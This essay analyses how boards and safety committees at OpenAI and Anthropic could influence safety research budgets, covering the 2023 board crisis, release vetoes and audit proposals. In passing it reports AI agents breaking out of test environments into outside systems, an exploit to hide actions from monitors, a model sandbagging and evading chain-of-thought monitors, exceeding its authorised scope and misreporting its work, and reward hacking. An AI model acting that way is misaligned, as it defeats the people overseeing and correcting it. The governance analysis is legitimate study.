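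He had a point about the team, because OpenAI offered the compute in July 2023 for solving a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But the problem was aligning superintelligence, and the announcement described this work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's version, the company can also count processors used to test a chatbot before release or train it to refuse dangerous requests, which it would have had to do anyway. Whether or not Altman intended it, this is much like the earlier model, in which the CEO met a target by counting product work as safety research.

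His wording was more generous in another respect, because he left out "secured to date". Taken literally, it promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which in the second year of the example would be 60 units rather than 20. Neither Kwon's letter, as BNN Bloomberg reported it, nor Altman's post included a figure for how much compute any kind of safety research was receiving. The senators could not set a budget, and the answer gave them little to follow up on.

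### Safety teams at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has kept reorganising. It formed a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving the members to other roles and making its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). In March 2026, Altman reportedly handed responsibility for safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman. The source for this, Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, deserves some caution because it is a small website's summary of reporting by The Information. If the report is correct, the head of safety must now request processors from the executive who also needs them to train the next model, and most disagreements between the two will end without reaching the CEO or the board.

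By August 2026 Achiam had left, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disputes this impression in a post that thezvi quotes. Roon says the alignment team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". Roon thinks teams dissolve more because of the people in them than because the company has dropped their work, and says the current researchers look for deceptive behaviour in models much as the Superalignment team did. Thezvi replies that most of this work improves present or near-future systems, with only a hope that it will carry over to much more capable ones. Roon belongs to the team and should know whether it is short of processors, but ranking it among the "most compute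 rich" programs doesn't show whether it gets 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power or 20.

OpenAI probably did put more resources into some kinds of safety that summer. In July 2026 its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by slowing the growth of its models, which included pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also began monitoring its most capable models much more closely during training and testing, and says these safeguards "require meaningful compute". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said of Astra, the company's newest model, that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". OpenAI had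 also moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on securing its own systems.

These costs are real, and they count against the idea that managers will never put safety ahead of products. They also fit Altman's 2024 definition of the promise, so OpenAI could get much of the way to 20 per cent by monitoring today's models, without giving any more computing power to research on future ones.

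### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic moved people on a similar scale a few months earlier. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide push that began in early April. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers stopped training new models and turned to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

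That same April, Anthropic imposed a roughly month-long freeze on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Many of these tasks had flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and returned them to training only after repairs.

So a lab's managers can reassign a lot of people within weeks when they want to, even at the expense of products. But Anthropic moved these people to security work, because attackers would want to steal its new Mythos model, its staff were using many more autonomous agents than its monitoring could handle, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. A theft or breach would have hurt Anthropic as well as its customers, so even without a threat from trustees, its managers had a strong commercial reason to prevent one. They have no comparable reason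 to support long-horizon research. Anthropic says the security push took priority over research where necessary, but doesn't say whether any long-horizon safety researchers had to put their projects aside.

### Whether any mission body took part

Members of a mission body do appear in some of these accounts, but always as people who also had a job in management:

| Decision | Who reportedly made or announced it | Members of a mission body among them |
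|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent, July 2023 | Altman argued for the team; Sutskever and Leike announced it | Altman and Sutskever |
| Refusals of flex compute, 2023–24 | McGrew, Murati and others | None named |
| End of the Superalignment team, May 2024 | The company; Altman and Brockman explained the new approach | Altman |
| End of the Mission Alignment team, February 2026 | The company | None named |
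| Transfer of safety to the research chief, March 2026 | Altman | Altman |
| Reassignment of Anthropic's engineers, April 2026 | The security team directed the effort | None named |

None of these accounts describes OpenAI's independent directors or Anthropic's trustees approving, opposing or asking about an allocation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because boards rarely publish their minutes and a trustee's private question to a manager would not be made public. In the month it disbanded the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and the committee may have discussed compute. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker's sources believed that Altman's allies had filled the board by then. If they are right, few of the directors were likely to challenge him.

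The Trust's appointees held a majority of Anthropic's board in the month the security push began, so the Trust could have influenced it. But Anthropic credits the security team with starting the push and does not mention the Trust or the board in the post. Anthropic wrote the post to persuade readers that it takes safety seriously, so it would have had reason to mention an intervention by independent trustees.

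## Could OpenAI's board have used gentler powers?

As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's independent directors never put the safety team's compute on the board's agenda, although they had the legal right to. In 2023 the nonprofit board fully controlled the operating company. It could have ordered a larger budget for the team, restricted what Altman could do without its consent, or had someone investigate him. If the board had many lawful options besides dismissal, the claim that mission bodies lack gentler powers looks wrong about the best-known case, and the directors may have chosen badly.

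Investors would have had little ground for complaint if the board had ordered the company to spend more on safety research. Fried and Reiter reproduce the statement each investor received, which advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

### What the directors could have done instead

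Any milder measure that Altman opposed would have needed the same four votes as the dismissal. It would also have left him in his job, with time to win over one of the four directors.

The option closest to steering research was a budget resolution. The directors could have voted to give the Superalignment team, say, 5 per cent of the company's processor time each quarter, and to have managers report its actual share every month. The board would have been better informed than usual, because Sutskever was both a director and the team's leader. The weak point was that Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, the managers who were reportedly turning down the team's requests, would have had to carry out the order. A resolution would at least have made further refusals clear disobedience, which a vaguely worded public promise could not do. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's servers. According to *Amoral Drift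 in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access.

But a budget resolution would not have dealt with the directors' complaint, which was that they could not trust what the CEO told them. If they doubted his account of a safety review, they would have had no better reason to believe his monthly compute report.

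**Written conditions** would have fitted that complaint better. The board could have required Altman to tell it before every major release and to let no model skip the internal safety review. It had apparently tried something like this informally. Khaleej Times reports that Shivon Zilis, the former director who described the board's alarm over the ChatGPT release, had raised concerns about Altman internally in "a couple of instances". Employees can understand a breach of a written condition, and the directors badly needed an explanation that employees would accept. The directors would still have had to detect the breach, and powerful people's promises are worth little without enforcement. Gold and Delouya report that Altman himself testified that he had not trusted Musk's offer to reduce Musk's control of OpenAI over time, because he had seen at other start-ups that leaders rarely give up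 power over a successful company.

An **independent inquiry** would have produced the information that the other measures depended on. For example, Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, about a safety review. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says that he never asked Kwon. He also didn't ask Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Altman and Murati. An investigator could have spoken to both within a day or two. The memo also suggested that the directors talk to McGrew, who could have told them how much compute the safety team was getting. But Altman would have learned of a full inquiry quickly, and he ran the company whose staff and documents the investigators would need.

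A **safety committee** with its own staff would have taken longer to set up, but it might have passed without a fight because Altman could hardly have opposed it in public. If Murati's testimony in Dupré is right, Altman misreported the lawyers' view on skipping OpenAI's internal safety review. Staff who reported to the directors could have checked with the lawyers themselves and collected compute figures each quarter.

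**New directors** would have made the majority safer. The group held four of the six seats, so it needed every vote. With one more ally it would have held five of seven, and could have lost one and still had a majority. But recruiting a suitable person in confidence might have taken weeks, and an outsider who heard both sides might have agreed with Altman.

The last option was to **remove Altman from the board but keep him as CEO**. If the four had also removed Brockman as a director, they would have held every remaining seat and lost control only if two of them defected. They could then have commissioned an inquiry or written a budget resolution without worrying about the next vote. Altman could still have rallied the staff and Microsoft against them, but employees would have had less reason to resign while he was still running the company.

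OpenAI adopted several of these measures soon afterwards:

| Alternative | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Budget resolution | None reported |
| Written conditions on the CEO | None reported, though the new board adopted general governance guidelines |
| Independent inquiry | WilmerHale's review, after the dismissal |
| Safety committee | OpenAI announced one in May 2024 |
| New directors | Two in November 2023 and three more in March 2024 |
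| Altman as CEO without a board seat | November 2023 to March 2024 |

So four of the six proved workable within about six months. But Altman accepted the first of them in a settlement that also removed three of the directors who had voted against him, and he might have fought the same measures if the old board had imposed them. Nobody is known to have tried the two that would have restricted him most.

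### How the directors explain their choice

Sutskever's answers in the released pages of his deposition suggest three reasons why he did not propose something milder, although nobody there asks him about it.

Sutskever was afraid of losing the majority he had waited so long for, which is also why he hid the discussions from Altman. His fear was reasonable, since he and Altman had recently discussed whether Toner should leave the board. His memo described what he called subtle retaliation against Murati after she had given Altman feedback. If he believed this, he had reason to think that raising the matter openly would backfire. But the fear of losing the majority explains the surprise better than it explains the dismissal, because a surprise vote to remove Altman and Brockman from the board would have protected the majority just as well.

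He also thought he already had the facts. He "fully believed" what Murati told him, and when a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he replied that it had not occurred to him. He had collected evidence for a long time, but his statement that the process was rushed could still be true of the board as a whole.

Finally, he did not consider dismissal drastic, because he expected little reaction from the staff. Toner seems to have been similarly optimistic. *Amoral Drift* quotes her as saying that the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". Directors who expect a dismissal to go smoothly have little reason to look for a gentler measure, especially one that would take months and leave the CEO in charge of the evidence.

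Toner's testimony adds a reason why the directors might have thought gradual steps were pointless. According to Fortune (2026), the "pattern of behavior" she described included resistance to the board's oversight. Conditions, committees and budget orders are all forms of oversight, and if Altman had already resisted oversight, the directors might have expected him to resist these too. McCauley's testimony that the nonprofit structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed supports the same explanation. Neither statement shows that the directors considered a specific alternative and rejected it.

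Sutskever has since made a remark that supports the gentler course, though it was about AGI and not the dismissal. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing such a person will be much like choosing between politicians. If he is right, replacing one CEO with another achieves less than he assumed in his memo, and rules that bind any CEO become more valuable.

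### Why the attempt failed

OpenAI's board had gentler legal powers in 2023 than firing the CEO, so the claim that its powers were too coarse is false as a statement of law. A weaker version of the claim holds, because a mild sanction stays mild only if the other side accepts it. On the day it dismissed Altman, the board removed Brockman as a director but kept him as an employee, and he resigned within hours. He was reacting mainly to Altman's dismissal, so this is an imperfect test, but it shows how an executive whom the company badly needs can turn a partial sanction into a complete departure. If Altman had threatened to resign over a budget resolution, the directors would have faced much the same choice as if they had set out to fire him. However, a threat to leave over a few percentage points of compute would have been less believable and attracted less sympathy from the staff.

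**Poor preparation and communication** has the most direct evidence, from WilmerHale's findings and the sworn testimony of Sutskever and Nadella. Sutskever also said that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that they only sometimes attended board meetings in person. He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, who had an obvious interest in making the old directors look inattentive. Even so, a board that had interviewed Kwon, chosen an interim CEO who wanted the job and written down its reasons would surely have done better, though it might still have lost.

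According to *Amoral Drift*, the board might have lost because the people OpenAI could not do without had large financial stakes in its growth. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about public companies. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by abandoning a costly social commitment. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but knows that her vote will not decide the takeover, so she feels no responsibility for the result and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and abandon the commitment themselves. The usual remedy is to give shareholders less power, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

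The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the two companies guarded against pressure from shareholders but overlooked pressure from employees and suppliers who hold equity. Start-ups are short of cash, so they pay employees and some suppliers partly in equity. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or their computers, which an ordinary shareholder cannot. At OpenAI they had a great deal to lose. A February 2024 sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the equity at zero. The nonprofit board had no shareholders of its own and was far from the daily work, so it may not have anticipated how the staff and Microsoft would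 react.

The chapter presents its account of November 2023 as speculation, and the motives are hard to prove. Sutskever denied worrying about his equity, and an employee on a fixed salary might also have signed the letter to keep their workplace from collapsing. But the argument holds even if some signatories weren't thinking about money, as long as enough of them had a strong reason to prefer growth, and they plainly did.

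If the chapter is right, the company would have to change how it pays people as well as what powers the board has. It could tie the number of shares employees receive to safety results, but somebody would have to measure those results. Shares also typically vest within three years, which makes them a poor reward for work on dangers that may be decades away. Alternatively, the company could pay cash to people who would otherwise want equity. It could raise the cash through debt that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. According to the chapter, though, too few investors would probably buy such debt.

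Fried and Reiter blame directors who answer to nobody. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it can't easily tie pay to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Mission guardians have neither investors who can replace them nor rewards for serving the mission well, so they may do too much as well as too little. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", the guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

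The main example is Ben & Jerry's. For about two decades, its independent directors settled their disagreements with its parent company, Unilever, in private. Then in July 2021 they announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, several American states sold its securities, and it lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything needed to go on selling there permanently, so the directors' announcement led to the outcome they most wanted to prevent. After Unilever spun off the ice cream business in 2025, the new parent company imposed term limits that disqualified the chair and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the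 changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems at OpenAI, where investors were nearly ruined and safety-minded researchers later left. They admit that two cases are not many, and say they do not know whether society is better or worse off with such directors at OpenAI. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Their argument explains well why the directors were willing to risk other people's money, but it explains less well why they skipped the inquiry, since careless preparation also hurt their own cause. Directors who could be replaced might have been more careful.

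### What each explanation predicts about budget powers

The explanations differ most over a board that holds budget powers and tries to use them:

| Explanation | What should happen when the board orders a change in the research budget | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse lever | Managers comply only as far as the threat of dismissal reaches | Managers carry out an unwelcome order that the board would not fire anyone for ignoring |
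| Poor preparation | The order works if the board has its own figures and staff and gives clear reasons | A well-prepared board fails anyway |
| Financial stakes | Small orders pass, but staff and partners resist any that threaten the share price | Staff and partners accept a costly order |
| Unaccountable directors | Orders range from approving everything to reckless intervention | Such boards give moderate, sensible orders for many years |

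If the third explanation is right, a board has more scope for fine control than the fate of the 2023 board suggests. Employees revolted when they thought the whole company might collapse. They would hardly threaten to leave because a safety team's share of compute had risen from 2 to 4 per cent. They might do so over an order to hand over a fifth of all processors, so their financial stakes would limit how far a board could move the budget but still allow small adjustments. Managers could still stall those adjustments, but they would not have the support of a letter signed by nine in ten of their colleagues.

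Fried and Reiter's argument is harder to test, because it allows for boards doing either too little or too much. Their two examples suggest that budget powers make less difference than one might expect. OpenAI's directors could direct the company's funds and staff and the Ben & Jerry's directors could not, yet both boards ended up taking a drastic step. The Ben & Jerry's board had a modest say over money, since its chair could select organisations to receive donations from Unilever. Unilever could refuse consent on reasonable grounds, and in March 2024 an arbitrator upheld one such refusal. When Unilever turned down the next selections too, the board sued. So a right to direct small sums does not guarantee that disputes will stay small, particularly if the company can veto each payment.

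The events of November 2023 don't show which explanation is right, because all four causes were present at once. The employees' letter could have reflected their equity or the board's silence. The board's haste could have come from inexperience, from the directors' freedom to ignore investors, or from a justified fear of losing a vote. It would help to know whether employees with little equity were less likely to sign, or how the staff would have reacted to a dismissal the board had explained properly. Neither answer would show whether managers would have obeyed a budget resolution, because the board didn't pass one.

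OpenAI's current directors could test whether a gentler power works by passing a resolution on how the company divides its processors each quarter. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, may not see this as the board's job. *Amoral Drift* cites a February 2024 interview in which he described his role as "governance" rather than "day-to-day operations", and most managers would consider dividing processors part of operations.

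## Can a power to block model releases steer research?

OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the board and its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

Blocking a release should harm the company far less than firing the CEO, because the CEO keeps the job, employees keep their equity, and customers can go on using the older models. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day Altman gave the keynote at its annual developers' conference, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Nobody has suggested that the company held the model back against his wishes, and a veto that overruled him would probably cause more trouble. A committee can also use a veto repeatedly, stopping one model and clearing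 the next, whereas three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats.

Unlike control of a budget, a veto can stop a project but cannot start or fund one. If the committee blocks a model, managers decide how to use the processors that would have served it to customers. They could give the processors to a safety team or use them to begin training the next model sooner.

The committee could try to bargain, for instance by refusing to clear a model until long-horizon safety research gets 8 per cent of the lab's compute. But if the model is safe, the committee has no safety concern about the release for the company to address. The threat would lack credibility, like a threat to fire a good CEO, because the committee would rather clear a safe model than lose the revenue over a separate dispute about research.

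### From a release test to a research budget

A veto can still affect research spending indirectly. If a lab cannot sell a model until it passes a safety test, every day of delay loses revenue. Managers can shorten the delay by paying in advance for testing, safeguards and repairs, and they will keep spending more as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar of lost revenue.

Assume that each day of delay costs the lab $10 million. The table compares an ordinary test with a stricter one that doubles every delay. All the numbers are invented.

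| Spending on testing and safeguards | Delay, ordinary test | Spending plus cost of delay | Delay, stricter test | Spending plus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 days | $600 million | 120 days | $1,200 million |
| $100 million | 30 days | $400 million | 60 days | $700 million |
| $200 million | 15 days | $350 million | 30 days | $500 million |
| $300 million | 8 days | $380 million | 16 days | $460 million |

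Managers do best by spending $200 million on safety under the ordinary test and $300 million under the stricter one. By tightening the test, the committee has added $100 million to the safety budget without ordering anyone to spend it, and a smaller change to the test would have a smaller effect. So a committee that controls the standard can change safety spending by a little or a lot, which the threat of dismissal doesn't allow. OpenAI's committee has some of this control, since the company said in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework that sets the criteria for launches.

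Suppose a manager is considering spending another $100 million on research into controlling systems that may exist in ten years. This research doesn't shorten any of the delays in the table, so to the manager it costs $100 million and saves nothing. The veto may even hurt this research. Testing and long-term research require many of the same skills and processors, so a lab in a hurry to pass a test has a reason to move people from long-term research to testing.

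A release test would reward long-horizon research only if the model could not pass without that research. That could happen if existing methods were plainly inadequate and the committee refused to accept them.

### What OpenAI paid for before releasing Astra

OpenAI's preparations for GPT-6 Astra are the closest example of this mechanism. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards for such a model, during development as well as before release. OpenAI could not sell Astra, or even use it widely inside the company, until those safeguards were in place.

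OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for misbehaviour needed about 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored inference (running a trained model). A lab that devoted half of its compute to monitored inference would need about another tenth of its compute for the monitors. This figure is separate from the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023.

The company also trained Astra to be harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Before most employees could use Astra models as coding agents, the models had to pass a new set of alignment tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as blocking. This condition gives OpenAI's researchers a reason to support alignment work, because a failed test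 would deprive them of the best available tool for their other projects. When OpenAI began moving paused research into more secure computing environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

Release conditions can therefore shift real resources. But most of this spending protected Astra or its immediate successors, as the invented example would predict.

OpenAI's tests also found a problem that needs longer-term research. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded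 that it was important to develop ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought, but released Astra the same day.

The company had an argument for releasing Astra, because the worrying results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, the release weakens the case that a veto will lead a lab to fund long-horizon research. If OpenAI could not have released Astra until it had better auditing methods, every manager who wanted the revenue would have had a reason to fund them. Because OpenAI could release Astra without them, auditing research has to compete with everything else for processors.

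Managers may also fund work that raises a model's scores without making it safer to the same degree. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and built a test of whether a model would break into the surrounding security systems when it could not solve its task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account to clarify how the test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The improvement may be real, but a manager who must get a model past a known test will first fund progress on that test, whether or not the progress carries over.

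### Who decided to hold models back

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations. In September it became an independent board committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee is a second check on decisions that managers make first. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. Here is what the company's announcements and press accounts report about particular decisions:

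| Decision | Who made or explained it | Reported role of the committee or board |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the o1 model, 2024 | OpenAI | Both reviewed the safety assessment |
| Two-week pause in some training, announced August 2026 | OpenAI, without naming a person or body | None |
| Restart of the largest training run, 28 August 2026 | OpenAI, without naming a person or body | None |
| Judgement that Astra was safe enough to release, September 2026 | OpenAI, without naming a person or body | None |
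| Eleven-day pause in training, September 2026 | OpenAI, without naming a person or body | None |
| Holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained it | None |

The committee may have done more than this. OpenAI's 2024 rules require the company's leaders to brief it on safety tests before major releases, so it should have seen the results for Astra and could have asked for changes in private. But the announcements of its work do not mention any model it delayed or stopped. When the OpenAI Foundation announced a new committee member six days after Astra's release, it described the committee's responsibilities but gave no example of a decision.

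The new member was Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He and Kolter could both evaluate a research budget, but OpenAI has given them power over releases and no vote on how the company spends its money. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the operating company's board, as Fortune (2025) reported when the attorneys general approved the arrangement. Christiano has the same observer status.

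The pauses of August and September also concerned training, while the power OpenAI announced in 2024 was to delay a release. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause. OpenAI has not said whether any of the idle processors went to long-horizon research.

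In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

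A committee of part-time directors is poorly suited to making decisions like these. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, a serious alert goes straight to its safety, security and research teams, who should stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In such an emergency, the employee on call has more real authority than the committee.

OpenAI now favours even earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would be a stronger incentive than a release test because missing evidence would delay research as well as sales. The requirement would strengthen the mission body only if the committee, rather than another group of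 managers, decided whether the evidence was good enough.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra at least has a stated reason. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. Beaumont attributes the concerns to the company's researchers. Customers would also object to an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly, so a manager with no interest in long-term safety might have made the same choice. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when they were under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models.

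### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Trust has no veto over releases. The company sets its own conditions in a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to it. The board had to consult the Trust before approving them, but did not have to follow its advice.

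Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The formal rules limit what could have happened that February, but they do not establish what the trustees or directors did. If the trustees objected, the board could lawfully have gone ahead anyway. The Trust's appointees gained their majority on the board only in April, so in February they could not have won a vote on their own. If the trustees agreed, the people whose job is to protect the mission accepted the loss of the strictest condition on the company's research. They might have had a good reason, because a safety-minded lab that stops while less careful rivals continue may not make anyone safer. The directors'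 votes alone would not show which happened, because directors can approve a policy that the trustees advised against.

The pledge could encourage longer research projects than a test for the next model could, because its condition was set further ahead. A company that expects to reach a dangerous level of capability in three years, and believes it will have to stop there without better safeguards, has a reason to start the research now. But managers will invest in that research only if they expect the condition to still apply when the company reaches that level. Anthropic removed its pledge when competition had made a pause a greater disadvantage, and managers at any lab can reasonably expect labs to weaken other distant conditions in the same way.

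### Unused vetoes and overused ones

The veto held by OpenAI's committee may have an effect despite the committee's thin record, because managers who expect a refusal will repair a model or hold it back before the committee has to act. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example. Jain's team may have known what Kolter and his colleagues would accept and seen no point in asking, or it might have held the model back even if the committee did not exist. In both cases, the public would see a model held back and no veto. Internal documents could distinguish the two, for instance if they showed that managers had set their release criteria by what the committee had told them, or had submitted the model and then withdrawn it.

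A committee can also make its veto credible with little harm to the lab, by refusing or delaying a minor model early on. Managers would then take the veto seriously when a more important model came up. A board has no comparably harmless way to show that it would fire a CEO.

In the invented example, a large lab could absorb the $150 million cost of a 15-day delay, but a year's delay would cost $3.65 billion. A committee that regularly imposed year-long delays would threaten the value of the employees' shares, giving staff and investors much the same reasons to revolt as they had in November 2023. Rivals without a mission body would also benefit. Fried and Reiter argue that such firms will rush to take up profitable opportunities that a guarded firm gives up for its mission. If they do, the public might face a similar risk from another company's model.

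The Ben & Jerry's dispute suggests that even a narrow power can be expensive to use. In 2021 the company's independent directors refused to renew one licence in one country, which was much like a veto. Shares in Unilever, its parent company, fell 8 per cent in the first week and more than a fifth over the next six months, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Many other things affect the share price of a company that size, so the refusal cannot explain the whole fall. Even so, Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever lost far more market value during the dispute than Ben & Jerry's itself was worth.

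A committee that wants to keep its power will therefore probably block only obviously dangerous models, where employees and the public might support it. It is unlikely to block a model because the lab does too little long-horizon research, since that model can be safe to use even if the lab doesn't know how to control the one it will build in five years.

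## What would let a mission body influence a research budget?

A mission body that wants to get a safety team a few more processors needs powers it can use every quarter without stopping a product or losing a CEO. It could require regular reports on how the lab uses its compute and staff, hire its own technical people, reserve a share of compute in advance, approve the annual research budget, or fund research directly. Each of the first four powers intrudes on managers more than the one before, and the last bypasses them.

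The directors of OpenAI's operating company could introduce the reports, the staff, the reserved share and the budget vote by passing a resolution. Anthropic's directors could do the same, unless the 61 per cent rule prevents it. Anthropic's trustees can only ask for information and hope that the directors they elected introduce these measures.

### Reports that someone checks

Every quarter, managers would report how many processor-hours and researchers went to each line of research, using categories the mission body had approved. A lab that rations its processors presumably already records which team ran which job, so most of the work would be agreeing on the categories. An outside auditor would pick a sample of jobs, ask the researchers what they were for, and compare the answers with the report. The auditor would need access to the lab's records and would have to keep them confidential.

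Managers who wanted to comply in form only could report what they had budgeted instead of what the teams had used, but the auditor would see the difference in the usage records. They could also count an hour on an old chip as equal to an hour on a new one, which would have hidden the disparity the Superalignment researchers described when they complained that they got the oldest machines. A rule about chip speed would prevent this. Or managers could list someone who spends half the week fixing a product as a full-time safety researcher, which the auditor would have to talk to people to discover.

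Reports hardly slow a lab down, because nobody has to wait for permission, but they can distort priorities if directors start to value whatever the report counts. If it counts staff and compute, for example, a promising idea that needs two people and almost no compute would look neglected.

In the earlier model, better figures made the existing threat of dismissal enforceable but left the threshold at 4 per cent. In practice they might have a slightly larger effect, since a CEO who has to explain a falling share to the board every quarter may prefer not to let it fall.

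### Staff who work for the directors

A report can show that a safety team got 2 per cent of the compute, but directors also need to know whether the team could have made good use of 4 per cent. A board committee could employ three or four experienced researchers to read the team's proposals, attend the quarterly budget meetings and tell the committee when managers had refused a good experiment. The directors would then gain some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because the researchers would supply the time and expertise that directors lack for investigating proposals.

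Hiring these people would be hard because the lab and its competitors want them too, and paying them in the lab's shares would give them the same reason to favour growth as the other employees. The committee would also need the sole right to dismiss them. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could supervise such a staff, although neither has a vote on the operating company's board.

Managers could undermine the arrangement without openly opposing it, by inviting the reviewers only after the real decision or by sending them more documents than four people can read. Even if managers don't interfere, a reviewer who hopes to work at the lab next year may avoid making enemies there. Even honest reviewers would slow decisions, since team leaders would have to explain each large request twice.

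### What the promises of September 2026 would reveal

AI companies promised more outside scrutiny in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

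According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring too. An independent board committee receives reports from both and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

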